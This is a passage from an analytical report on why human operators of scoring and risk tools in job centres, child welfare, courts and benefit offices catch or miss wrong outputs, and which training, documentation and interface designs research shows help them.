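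Judges are used to weighing evidence, but they would need to be taught, among other things, how the police arrived at the total. Unless the scoring adjusts for missing answers, a man who would get 30 points on all twenty questions might get 20 because the officer asked only twelve. A judge who sees only the 20 cannot tell whether the man is less dangerous or the officer asked fewer questions.

The judge would also need to know what the questions leave out. A man who walks around a woman's house at night and keeps buzzing her entryphone may not have done anything explicitly violent, so he may get a low score on a scale that measures violence. The judge can read about this behaviour in the woman's statement, but she may give it too little weight if she thinks the score already reflects it.

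It would be hard to calculate an override rate for these judges. An employment counsellor overrides the tool by clicking on a different profile, but a judge who disagrees with a risk score just makes a different ruling, and she may have reasons for it unrelated to the score.

### Child-welfare workers who noticed wrong scores

The best-known evidence that operators can catch wrong scores in real work comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide which ones the county should investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool helps them by using the family's history in county records to calculate a score from 1 to 20.

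*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a software fault that miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so the screen showed the wrong score for some calls. The researchers worked out the correct scores and found that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

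Kawakami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed and observed child welfare workers who used a scoring tool. The workers had received little information about how the tool calculated its scores, so they could not follow its reasoning. But they had the call about a child, which often contained details that the model did not use, and they knew from experience what such calls usually mean. They could use this knowledge to judge whether a score made sense, even without knowing the model's weights.

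Allegheny shows that people don't always defer to a score, but not that a visible rule is what helps them. It also doesn't show that workers would notice every kind of error. A worker who knows a family's history may notice when a wrong input produces a score that doesn't fit it. But if a weight is wrong for all families of a certain kind, their scores will all be off in the same way, and workers may come to see them as normal. Workers were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them.

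Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Human Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores*, analysed verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to extremely high or low ones. When their decision differed from the score, they said this was partly because the algorithm put too much emphasis on historical data.

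That is a reasonable criticism of a model built from records, since a family may have changed since the last entry. But Eiermann and colleagues describe it as a rationalisation, and caseworkers could use it to defend almost any departure from the score. A caseworker who makes this criticism may have noticed that an old report no longer applies, or she may have decided before seeing the score.

A single override rate is also hard to interpret when workers follow a tool only for extreme scores. Suppose a tool recommends investigation for every score in the upper half of its range, and workers handle 100 calls. They follow its recommendations for the 20 most extreme scores. For the other 80 they ignore its recommendations, but half of their decisions happen to match them. The log will contain 60 agreements, although the tool influenced at most 20 decisions.

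### Three offices with the same override rate

Very different offices can have the same low override rate. The table describes three hypothetical offices that each handle 10,000 profiles and change 58 of them, which is the Polish rate. For simplicity, none of them changes a correct profile.

| Office | Wrong profiles | Errors that staff notice | Profiles changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tool, careful staff | 58 | 58 | 58 |
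| Faulty tool, staff who miss errors | 2,000 | 58 | 58 |
| Faulty tool, staff who notice errors but hold back | 2,000 | 1,000 | 58 |

The override rate is the share of results that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those errors that staff notice and the share of noticed errors that they change. In the third office this is 20 percent × 50 percent × 5.8 percent, or 0.58 percent. A log shows only the override rate, not the three shares behind it. In a real office, staff would also change some correct results, which would add a fourth unknown.

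Only staff in the second office accept the tool's output uncritically, and only they would benefit from training in recognising errors. No changes are needed in the first office. In the third, better training might raise the number of errors staff notice from 1,000 to 1,500, but they would still change only 87 of them if they held back as before.

Poland was probably not like the first office, given the faults in the formula and the job centres' verdict on it. It is much harder to choose between the other two, and both may describe the same counsellor. Counsellors probably missed some errors because their interviews lasted four or five minutes, and they probably let others stand because they had to justify any change and feared their supervisors.

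### What would tell these offices apart

The most useful addition to override records and operators' accounts would be a set of cases where it is known whether the result was wrong. A fault in Allegheny produced such cases by accident. An agency could also mix test files with planted errors into the normal workload, or ask experienced staff to reassess a random sample of old cases without seeing the original score. The sample must include results that operators accepted, because reviewing only overrides would leave out the errors that nobody noticed.

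Suppose an agency does this for 1,000 cases in each of two offices and finds 100 wrong scores in each. In the first office, staff had overridden 30 of the wrong scores and 90 of the 900 correct ones. In the second, they had overridden 12 of the wrong scores and 108 of the correct ones. Both offices have an override rate of 12 percent, but staff in the first were three times as likely to override a wrong score as a correct one, while staff in the second were equally likely to override either.

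For the Polish system, it would have been difficult even to define a wrong score, because a person's "employment potential" can't be looked up like an apartment's sale price. An office could check whether people in the third profile later found work, but they received less help because of that profile, so the profile itself might have caused the unemployment it predicted. Reviewers could more easily check the inputs, for instance by repeating the interview and comparing the answers with those the first counsellor entered.

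Software could also record those answers, including any that a counsellor changed after seeing the profile. This would show how often counsellors corrected a result by adjusting the inputs. But it might also make the practice harder to detect, because counsellors who knew about the log could decide on the answers before entering them.

To find out how many errors staff notice but leave alone, an agency has to reduce the effort and risk of disagreeing with the tool. It could let operators mark a result as doubtful without changing it and without their managers seeing the mark. Or it could drop the written justification for overrides in a random selection of offices. If the Polish override rate had risen from 0.58 to 5 percent in offices without the requirement, this would have suggested that the requirement was deterring many changes. Someone would still need to check whether the additional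 changes were right, because a counsellor who can override with one click may do it for a client who complains loudly.

### Knowledge, time, information and authority

When an operator lets a wrong result stand, a lack of technical knowledge is only one possible cause, and logs and official evaluations rarely separate it from the others. One way to separate them is to change a single condition and see whether the operator then acts. If she spots the error when she has half an hour instead of five minutes, she lacked time. If she spots it as soon as someone shows her the points or a missing document, she lacked information. If she has both the time and the information and still sees nothing wrong, she lacked knowledge. If she describes the error to a researcher but leaves the result as it is, she lacked authority, or believed she did.

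By this test, ignorance of the labour market did not cause the Polish counsellors' difficulties with homeless clients. They knew that an employer might turn away someone without an address, but the form had no place to record this, and several counsellors worked around it.

The Basque judges come closer to actually lacking knowledge, if the EDPS is right that they did not know how to interpret the score. But the report they receive might give them some of that knowledge if it stated which questions the police had asked.

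In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, lack of knowledge was apparently not the main obstacle to checking the output. The scheme compared the income welfare recipients had reported with tax-office data and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the understanding and, in theory, the power to override the system, but many processed notices without a proper review because internal targets rewarded the number issued over their accuracy. More training in how the comparison worked would therefore have done little to help the people who received the notices.

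Several causes can also keep an operator from catching a single error. For example, the Polish jobseeker gets 8 points for wanting health insurance because two questions cover it. A counsellor needs some understanding of scoring to see that this counts one fact twice, which can be taught in an afternoon. She also needs access to the points, a few minutes to work out whether they changed the profile, and a manager who will accept the correction. While the ministry kept the points secret, she could not have applied any training on double counting.

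## Training: which kinds teach operators to find errors

Training can only help with errors that operators miss because they lack knowledge. It would not have given the Polish counsellors more time for interviews or protected them from their supervisors. Courses called "training" also teach very different things. The table shows four kinds, applied to the invented benefits office, where 95 of the 135 flagged claims are honest.

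| Kind of training | What a caseworker might learn |
|---|---|
| General AI literacy | A score can classify most claims correctly and still be wrong about most of the people it flags |
| How this model works | A new bank account earns 3 points and a shared address earns 2 |
| Where this model fails | Most of the flagged people who live in shared houses are honest |
| Practice with feedback | She decides 20 old claims, and after each one learns what the investigation found |

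To compare kinds of training, researchers have to observe what people do after the course. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat overreliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling or attitude. A caseworker may leave a course more sceptical of the score and still accept the same wrong results.

### General lessons about AI

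The caseworker could not learn from a general course how many flags in her own office are false, or which claims tend to get the wrong score.

In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Chiang and Yin gave laypeople short lessons on machine learning before they made decisions with a model's help. Some lessons covered machine learning in general, others covered the particular model, and some were interactive. A comparison group had no lesson. People who were good at the task relied less on the model where they could do better alone, if their lesson was both interactive and about that model. The lessons did not change weaker participants' reliance on the model.

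This result makes sense if spotting a bad recommendation requires some idea of the right answer. A caseworker who cannot tell an honest claim from a fraudulent one has nothing to compare the algorithm's score with, however much she knows about machine learning.

Other evidence on general AI literacy is hard to use because researchers often measure literacy by asking people to rate themselves. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) cite a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that most questionnaires rely on self-ratings, in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*. The German HR managers who rated their own literacy highest were worse at reading the plain dashboard, so a course that raised such ratings might not improve judgement.

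### Lessons about how the model works

The plain-English explanation of the formula in the apartment experiments was a lesson of this kind. It helped people predict what price the model would give, but it did not help them correct the model's worst error, and it did not cover when the formula would fail.

In 2020, Lai and colleagues used models to teach people how to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Some tutorials contained guidelines from scientific papers, and others contained examples, with explanations, that a program had chosen from the models' training data. In randomised experiments, the tutorials improved people's accuracy, whether or not they had a model's help during the test. Tutorials based on simple models were more useful than those based on a neural network, although the network was more accurate.

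That is an advantage of transparent models, but the study measured how well people judged reviews, not how well they caught a model's mistakes. Someone who learns from the model what a fake review looks like may make the same mistakes as the model and so fail to notice them.

Trainers can also tell operators how accurate the model is. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) cites an earlier experiment in which stating the model's accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect faded quickly once they saw the model at work.

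### Choosing examples of where a model fails

Mozannar and colleagues designed a method for choosing a few examples to teach people when to answer a question themselves and when to leave it to an AI system.

The trainer starts with past cases whose correct answers are known, and estimates how often the person and the AI would each get such a case wrong. If the person would be wrong at least as often as the AI, the person should defer, which means letting the AI answer. Otherwise, the person should decide alone.

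A learner cannot memorise thousands of cases, so each example has to represent many others. The method assumes that she treats a new case like the similar ones she remembers, and that the most similar ones influence her most. If she remembers no similar case, she follows a habit, such as deferring to the algorithm whenever she finds a question hard.

A program then draws a circle around each past case to mark the cases similar enough for the same lesson to apply. It tries circles of different sizes and calculates how many errors the learner would avoid if she made the same choice for every case inside. It picks the case and circle that avoid the most errors, adds them to the training, and repeats the search for the next example. In the experiment with real people, the researchers accepted only circles in which the right choice was the same for every case.

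Picking one example at a time might miss a combination that works better. But Mozannar and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse the result can be:

errors after the chosen lesson ≤ 0.63 × errors after the best possible lesson + 0.37 × errors with no lesson

Suppose a learner would make 40 errors with no lesson and 10 after the best possible lesson of the same length. The lesson the program chose would leave her with at most about 21 errors (0.63 × 10 + 0.37 × 40). This limit is proven only for the cases from which the program chose its examples, and only if the learner generalises as the method assumes.

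The method also works better if the trainer knows where people go wrong. In one set of computer simulations with 30 examples, the training program knew which cases the artificial learners found difficult, and they fell 6 percentage points short of the accuracy they would have reached by always choosing correctly between their own answer and the AI's. When the program did not know this, they fell 13 points short, not much better than the 17 points for learners who had no lesson. A benefits office would therefore need records of the mistakes made by its caseworkers as well as those made by the score.

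### What the learner does with each example

The lesson takes the learner through four steps for each example:

1. She answers a question about a short passage from Wikipedia, or presses a button to let the AI answer. She cannot see its answer before she chooses.
2. She sees the correct answer and the AI's answer.
3. She sees two more cases, one just inside the circle and one just outside it, where the right choice is different. The screen also lists ten words that are typical of the cases inside.
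4. She writes down a rule in her own words, for example that the AI is bad at questions about soccer.

Her rules stay on the screen during the test. For each new question, she has to judge whether one applies and then choose between her own answer and the AI's.

The researchers tested this on 150 online workers, with a simulated AI that was always right on some of 11 topics and always wrong on the others. Fifty people had the full lesson, with nine examples. Another 50 had a simpler lesson, with highlighted words but without the two contrasting cases or the list of typical words. The last 50 had no lesson, but during the test they could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

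Each answer received a score from 0 to 100 based on how closely its words matched the correct answer. People averaged 58.2 after the full lesson, 52.9 after the simpler lesson and 57.6 with no lesson. The full lesson helped about as much as seeing the AI's answers.

On questions that people answered themselves, those who had the full lesson scored 67.6 and those without a lesson scored 57.6. On questions left to the AI, the taught group scored lower, at 50.7 against 57.8. They had become better at recognising questions that they could answer well, but they still relied on the AI for too many questions that it got wrong. People without a lesson could look at the AI's answer and reject it if it seemed implausible.

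Only half of those who had the full lesson wrote accurate rules. Some of the others wrote rules that were too broad, for example, that the AI was good at questions about people, when the right topic was musicians. People with accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the group, though they may also have been more careful in general. Even the people with accurate rules often failed to follow them.

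### Matching a new case to a described failure

A trainer can also describe the model's weak spots instead of showing examples. In a study by Mozannar and others, descriptions of strengths and weaknesses helped people work with an image-recognition model. They did not improve people's accuracy on exam questions answered with help from a large language model, a system that answers questions in ordinary text. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) later investigated why the descriptions had not helped with the language model, in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*.

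Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding which failures are worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fit a description. The error ratio is the number of wrong results that fit the description, divided by the number of correct ones. Suppose 45 of the 135 flagged claims come from people in shared houses, and 40 of them are honest. The description "flagged people in shared houses" covers 40 of the 95 false flags, or 42 percent, and has an error ratio of 40 to 5, or 8. "Flagged people" covers every false flag, but its error ratio is only 95 to 40, or about 2.4, and it doesn't help the caseworker tell one flagged claim from another.

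Some models have few failures that meet both tests. On a set of school maths problems, five types of problem accounted for 37.6 percent of the errors made by the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the more capable GPT-4o, only one type met both tests, and it accounted for 11.2 percent of the errors. Both models are now dated, but a tool that makes fewer mistakes may give trainers fewer patterns to teach.

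The researchers then asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students in language technology and their friends, whether they would use the language model for each of 20 exam questions. The participants studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses, practised applying them, and judged the same questions again. They did not have to know the answers themselves. A test of their final answers might not show what they had learned, because someone may realise that a model is unreliable and still be unable to solve the problem.

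Eighteen of the 20 improved, but the results varied widely by subject:

| Subject of the question | Correct judgements before | Correct judgements after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

People improved most where a description clearly named the subject, and got worse where they seem to have applied the wrong description. For example, they had learned that the model was good at sociology, and probably treated moral scenarios as sociology. After the lesson, they expected the model to fail on only 3 of the moral scenario questions, down from 16, even though it often got these questions wrong.

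The overall improvement is also uncertain. Five questions matched none of the descriptions, and the correct response was to recognise this. People got none of these right before the lesson, when they had not yet read the descriptions, and 63 percent right afterwards. If the overall score counts these five among the 20 questions, they alone would raise it by about 16 percentage points, compared with an average gain of 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points for those with it. The study also had no untaught group, so it can't show whether people improve simply by judging the same questions twice.

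A caseworker would have the same difficulty deciding whether "shared houses" covers a student hall, a hostel or an adult son living with his parents. The red warning in the apartment study avoided this problem because it appeared on the unusual apartment itself, so nobody had to remember a description and recognise when it applied.

A transparent model may make some failures easier to teach. A trainer can find them by reading the rule, as the apartment researchers did, and describe them in terms of the inputs. Polish counsellors, for example, could have learned to watch for the double points for health insurance, since both answers were on the form. Such training would not have helped with facts the form left out, such as homelessness.

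### Practice with feedback

Trainers can also let operators experience failures instead of describing them. In an experiment published in 2008, Bahner and colleagues had people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later gathered more of the information needed to verify the aid's advice than those who had not. Operators have little chance of noticing an error if they don't look at the evidence, though they may still misinterpret what they find.

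Feedback requires a known right answer, which many offices do not have. In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) studied practice in screening reports of child maltreatment. They explain that most research on training assumes each case has a correct answer that fits both what the AI predicts and what the worker is trying to achieve. In social work, criminal justice and healthcare, this is often untrue. For example, a tool might predict whether a child will enter foster care within two years, while the worker has to decide whether anyone should visit the family now.

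One proposed aim of training is "critical use", in which a worker weighs a tool's prediction against knowledge that she has and the model lacks. In a randomised online experiment, novices practised making screening decisions with an AI score. Their disagreements with the score came to resemble those of experienced workers. They explained their decisions using written accounts of the cases, which the model had not used.

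Of these studies, this one is closest to the work of an operator with a risk score, but it measured how similar novices were to experienced workers, so the novices may also have picked up those workers' blind spots.

Little evidence shows whether practice works better than explanation. Kamali and colleagues report that Geissler and others compared five ways of teaching people to recognise AI-generated images. Examples with written explanations helped more than the other methods, which included written tips and practice with feedback. Another study found no significant benefit from a written checklist without examples. Both results concern images, in which a trainer can point to the fault.

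### Half an hour with intelligence analysts

Few training studies have tested professionals. Kamali and colleagues taught 32 US government intelligence analysts to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images. Each analyst judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute lesson and then judged another 40. In the lesson, an expert showed them 50 generated images and pointed out faults such as malformed hands, waxy skin and impossible shadows. The expert also showed seven real photographs with flaws from causes such as file compression, so that the analysts would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

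Everyone had the lesson, but some analysts saw one set of images before it and the other set afterwards, while the rest saw the sets in the opposite order. This allows a comparison between analysts who judged the same images with and without training. The paper's regression results imply these averages:

| Images | Correct without training | Correct after training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
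| Set A | 72% | 78% | 6 points |
| Set B | 68% | 73% | 5 points |

Kamali and colleagues report a gain of 9 percentage points, which seems too high. Analysts who saw set B first improved from 68 to 78 percent, and those who saw set A first improved from 72 to 73 percent. The 9 points are the difference between these two improvements. But both groups had the lesson, so this difference mainly shows that set A was easier.

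By the same method, the analysts improved by about 8 points on generated images and 3 points on real ones, although the paper attributes the benefit mainly to real images. A separate analysis in the paper, averaging the two orders, does support an improvement in telling generated images from real ones (p = 0.003).

Before the lesson, the analysts did no better than members of the public had in earlier research. Analysts without experience in digital forensics gained the most, but each experience group had only about ten people.

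The analysts' task was also easier to teach than checking a score, because the evidence was in the image itself. No AI system recommended answers to the analysts, so the experiment could not measure overreliance. It shows that professionals can learn to recognise certain faults in half an hour, but it does not show that they would reject a wrong recommendation.

### New cases and later tests

Operators have to apply their training to new cases, often months later, but the three studies with the most detailed results tested people in the same session as the lesson.

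| Study | Length of the whole session | Were the test cases new? |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues | About 20 minutes for those with a lesson | Yes, but mostly on the topics taught |
| Stringham and colleagues | Up to 75 minutes | No, people judged the same 20 questions twice |
| Kamali and colleagues | 90 minutes | Yes, apart from five images also shown in the lesson |

On topics that had not come up in the lesson, Mozannar and colleagues found that people with a lesson scored 70.9 on average and people without one scored 72.9. There were few such questions, and each average has a margin of error of more than 10 points, so a moderate effect in either direction is possible. But there is no sign that learning about the AI's weakness in one topic helped people find its weaknesses in others.

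These three studies don't show how long the benefit lasts, and research on misinformation suggests it may fade. Kamali and colleagues cite an evaluation which found that Facebook's tips for recognising false news made Americans 26.5 percent better at telling false news from real news, but that the effect did not last.

None of the three studies tested error detection directly by showing trained people a model's output and asking whether it was wrong. Trained participants in the Wikipedia study could not see the AI's answer when they chose whether to use it. The exam-question study asked people to predict failures, and the analysts judged images. Chiang and Yin came closer because they measured reliance on a model's recommendations.

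### The European supervisor's training list

In guidance separate from any legal duty to train staff, the EDPS recommends seven things for operators' training. It cites an experiment for only one of them, the examples of system failures. The table compares the recommendations with the evidence from this and earlier sections.

| What the EDPS recommends | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| Explain how the system works and what it can and cannot do | Mixed. Lessons about the model helped some people in Chiang and Yin's experiment, but knowing the formula did not help people correct the apartment prices |
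| Show examples of wrong outputs and teach how to respond to common ones | Some. Bahner and colleagues found more checking, and Mozannar and colleagues found better choices on some questions |
| Teach the procedure for accepting or rejecting an output, which may include deciding before seeing it | No test of such training. The disadvantage of visible weights disappeared when people priced apartments before seeing the model's price |
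| Teach the use of tools for correcting the system or taking back control | None in these studies |
| Explain the purpose of the check and which kind of error does more harm | None in these studies |
| Give criteria for cases without a clear right answer | None for the criteria, though Kawakami and colleagues tested practice on such cases |
| Adapt the training to people's experience and knowledge | Indirect. Less experienced people gained more in two small studies, but neither compared adapted with standard training |

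An item can be worth teaching even if no experiment has tested it. Caseworkers must learn which button rejects a score, for example. But an office that covers all seven items cannot assume that its staff will notice wrong scores. To find out whether they do, it would have to test them on cases with known errors.

The EDPS also describes a way to continue such practice on the job. Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray screening at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows screeners whether they found or missed them. The software is meant to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare, and it provides feedback that ordinary work does not.

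Test files with planted errors could do the same for caseworkers if the software told them at once whether they had caught each error. But if planted errors were much more common than real ones, caseworkers might learn to expect an error in every file and start rejecting correct scores. The benefits office would need to include test files with correct scores too.

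## Documentation and display: which information helps operators find errors

Operators have to remember what they learn in training. A caseworker may learn in March that the fraud score often flags honest people in shared houses, and not see such a claim until September. A document can stay within reach, and software can show the relevant line next to the score. But most documents about models are written for people who build, buy or approve them. A buyer wants to know how often the score is wrong across all claims, while a caseworker with ten minutes to review one flagged claim wants to know whether the score tends to get that kind of claim wrong, and what to check if it does.

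### Documents for choosing a model and documents for using one

The best-known format is the model card, a record of one or two pages that developers publish with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed nine sections for it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. The table applies these sections to the invented benefit-fraud score. The last column gives a rough judgement of how much each section would help an operator check a single flagged claim.

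| Section | What it might contain for the fraud score | Help with one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, contact address | Little, except for reporting a fault |
| Intended use | For new claims only, not renewals | Yes, if this claim is a renewal |
| Factors | Groups and conditions for which accuracy may differ, such as shared houses | Some |
| Metrics | The measures of accuracy and the reason for the 5-point threshold | Little |
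| Evaluation data | The past claims on which the designers tested the score | Little |
| Training data | The past claims from which they computed the points | Little |
| Quantitative analyses | Error rates for each group and for combinations of groups | Yes, if she can find her case in them |
| Ethical considerations | Risks and harms, such as late payments to honest people | Little |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, such as groups missing from the tests | Some |

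The intended readers of model cards listed by Mitchell and colleagues include developers, policymakers, organisations considering a model, and people affected by its results, but not the employee who has to act on an output. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. In medicine, few operators are likely to see a model card. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a qualitative study from a European network, notes that the cards are not yet widely used.

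*Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (Sendak, Gao and colleagues, 2020) describes the Model Facts label, a one-page sheet for front-line clinicians. The idea came from a planning discussion about a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital. The model was meant to help staff talk early with high-risk patients about the goals of their care. Somebody then asked whether staff could also use the score to decide who went to intensive care. The team didn't see what harm this might do until they remembered the pneumonia model that rated patients with asthma as low-risk.

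The label gives the model's name, location and version, a summary, the way it calculates risk, its test results, directions for use, warnings and other information. The example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its warnings tell clinicians not to use the model:

- in settings where nobody has evaluated it
- after a patient's first episode of sepsis
- in intensive care without further evaluation
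- to assign treatment automatically

A nurse can check most of these warnings against the patient, since she knows which ward he is on and can look up whether he has already had sepsis. These limits do not appear in the calculation, just as the Public Safety Assessment's exclusion of people charged with something they did in prison does not appear in its calculation.

Sendak and colleagues also object to a common measure of accuracy, the AUC. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient who has the condition above a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. They argue that it gives a clinician who has just received an alert nothing to act on, partly because it ignores how common the condition is. If fraud becomes more common in the benefits office, a larger share of the flags will be correct, but the AUC will stay the same as long as the model scores fraudulent and honest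 claims as before. A caseworker would learn more from the sentence "Of the last 135 people flagged here, 95 were honest."

That sentence would be true of only one office, so Sendak and colleagues want each new site to write and update its own label. The Duke University institute where they developed the label makes such sheets for its machine-learning projects, according to *Accelerating health system innovation*, an account of the institute. Other formats have followed. *Facts label for transparent communication of AI Risks in mental health technology* includes questions about the data behind a model, its inputs and outputs, and any clinical testing. These questions are more useful to a clinic choosing a product than to a therapist during a session.

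Sendak and colleagues wrote in 2020 that their label needed rigorous testing and was not yet ready for adoption. They contrasted it with "Drug Facts" boxes, short tables of a medicine's benefits and harms, which researchers have evaluated in several randomised trials.

### What readers get from a model card

Even people who work with models can have trouble with a standard model card. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) interviewed ten experts, who all doubted that an analyst without specialist training would understand a card or know how to act on it. The researchers then interviewed 20 such analysts, all of whom used machine-learning models at work but had no degree in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

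Each analyst first explored an existing card for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly explain what the model did. Several thought it sorted texts into categories but could not say which, and one mistook the dataset for the model. Three of those who answered correctly were unsure. A reader who doesn't know what an output means can make little use of the error rates further down the page.

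The researchers then showed the analysts an interactive card for the same model. The card opened with a short summary and hid technical details until the reader clicked on them. It had definitions, charts of the model's accuracy for different groups, and a warning when a group was too small for its figures to be reliable. Readers could also type in a sentence, see how the model classified it, and record that they disagreed.

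Eighteen of the 20 analysts found the interactive card easier to read and understand than the standard card. However, they had all seen the standard card first, so they already knew something about the model when they reached the interactive one. Four felt overloaded by the interactive card's text, charts and options. Much of what the analysts liked, such as plain language, a clear layout and warnings, would also work on a printed card.

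Crisan and colleagues did not test whether either card helped people notice wrong outputs, but their interviews suggest that an operator's document should avoid vague limits and information that is hard to find. One analyst said, "I would lose patience after 30-40 seconds" if finding something took much effort. Another wondered how anyone would know which uses were "unintended". A specific limit, such as "Not after a first episode of sepsis", is easier to apply because it names a fact that the reader can look up.

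Clinicians seem to want something similar. In the interviews for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, they asked for information that is always available while they use a tool, preferably inside the software. They also suggested replacing developers' jargon with statistical terms such as "false positives". Doctors learn these terms in training, but a caseworker may not have learned them, so her document should give counts of people instead.

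### A warning attached to the case

Software can show a warning only on the cases it concerns, so that the operator doesn't have to search a document for it. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested such warnings on 225 online workers. Each participant either judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, classified satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answer, and some also saw a short note, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", on the types of case that the AI often got wrong.

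The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves to control its mistakes. Each person saw 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases from one group where it was weak and one of five from another. The next table shows where the notes made a statistically significant difference.

| Task | Weak groups | AI with notes, compared with no AI, on all cases | AI with notes, compared with AI alone, on weak groups |
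|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | More accurate | No difference |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No difference | No difference |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | More accurate | More accurate on woodpeckers only |

Over all 30 cases, people who had the AI with notes were never significantly more accurate than people who had it without notes. On the cases with a note, they did better in only one of the six weak groups, the woodpeckers. People without any AI also did better on woodpeckers than people who saw the AI's answer without a note, so the note mainly undid the harm from bad advice by prompting people to use an ability they already had.

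People lacked that ability with the hotel reviews. A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is right 20 percent of the time, the opposite answer is right 80 percent of the time. Someone who reversed every answer that carried a note would have got seven of those ten reviews right, while someone who accepted them all would have got three. But participants did no better with notes than without, and Cabrera and colleagues think participants did not know whether to override the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Perhaps the notes should have said, "The AI is usually wrong about reviews like this one. Choose the opposite answer." With satellite images, people were about 90 percent accurate on their own and could already see the AI's mistakes.

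The red message in the apartment experiments fits this pattern, since it helped people who already knew that three bathrooms are unusual in a one-bedroom home.

Cabrera and colleagues also believe that the notes made people rely more on the AI in the 20 ordinary cases, because its errors now seemed confined to a few known types. The evidence for this is weak, since they report no significant difference in those cases between people who had notes and people who had only the AI's answers. If they are right, incomplete notes could also do harm. It was almost always safe to accept the AI's answer in the experiment when a case had no note, but caseworkers in an office that has found only half of its score's weak spots might take the absence of a note as a sign that the score is right and accept undiscovered errors.

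The researchers recommend keeping such notes simple, reserving them for common or serious errors, and making them specific enough to act on. People start to ignore alerts that appear constantly. They also suggest letting the people who use a model report its failures and others vote on the reports. In the benefits office, caseworkers who keep meeting honest people in shared houses may notice the pattern before the developers do.

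### Making people think before they accept the advice

Operators may not look at the evidence of an error even when all of it is on the screen. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested ways of making people look. Their 199 online participants saw photographs of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for something similar in flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognised, suggested replacements, and showed how much each would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

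In a quarter of the questions, the AI failed to recognise the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing a different one. If a photograph shows rice, chicken and peas, for example, but the AI lists only chicken and peas, anyone who compares the list with the photograph can see that the rice is missing. A list of recognised ingredients therefore comes closer than most explanations to letting people verify the answer.

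Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had one of three designs that the researchers call cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance:

- The person makes a decision, then sees the advice and can change the decision.
- The advice appears after a 30-second wait.
- The advice appears only if the person clicks a button to ask for it.

The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient to remove.

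| Questions | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Those where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately almost never found the right ingredient, while about half of those without an AI did. The forcing designs more than tripled the rate of correct answers, but it stayed below the rate for people working alone. People followed the wrong suggestion 64 percent of the time when it appeared immediately and 48 percent of the time with a forcing design.

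Across all questions, the forcing designs made no significant difference. On questions where the AI was right, correct choices fell from about 72 to 67 percent, as roughly calculated from the averages. This suggests that some people also failed to follow good advice. Whether the designs are worthwhile depends on whether following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

Buçinca and colleagues report the three designs together and found no significant differences between them, so the experiment does not show that deciding first is the best. The third apartment experiment provides some separate support for deciding first. This design also leaves a record that an office could use, because an auditor can compare the caseworker's first answer, the score and her final answer.

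Operators may resist these designs. People corrected the AI's errors best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so an office that chose its screen by a satisfaction survey might pick one that leads operators to miss more errors. The designs also helped some people more than others. The researchers divided participants into two halves by how much they said they enjoyed demanding mental work. Both halves became better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only the half who enjoyed such work more also became significantly better at choosing the best replacement.

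All participants were laypeople doing a harmless task. A caseworker who has to enter a judgement on 60 claims a day might start typing "no concerns" each time just to see the score.

### Help with reading a flawed additive model

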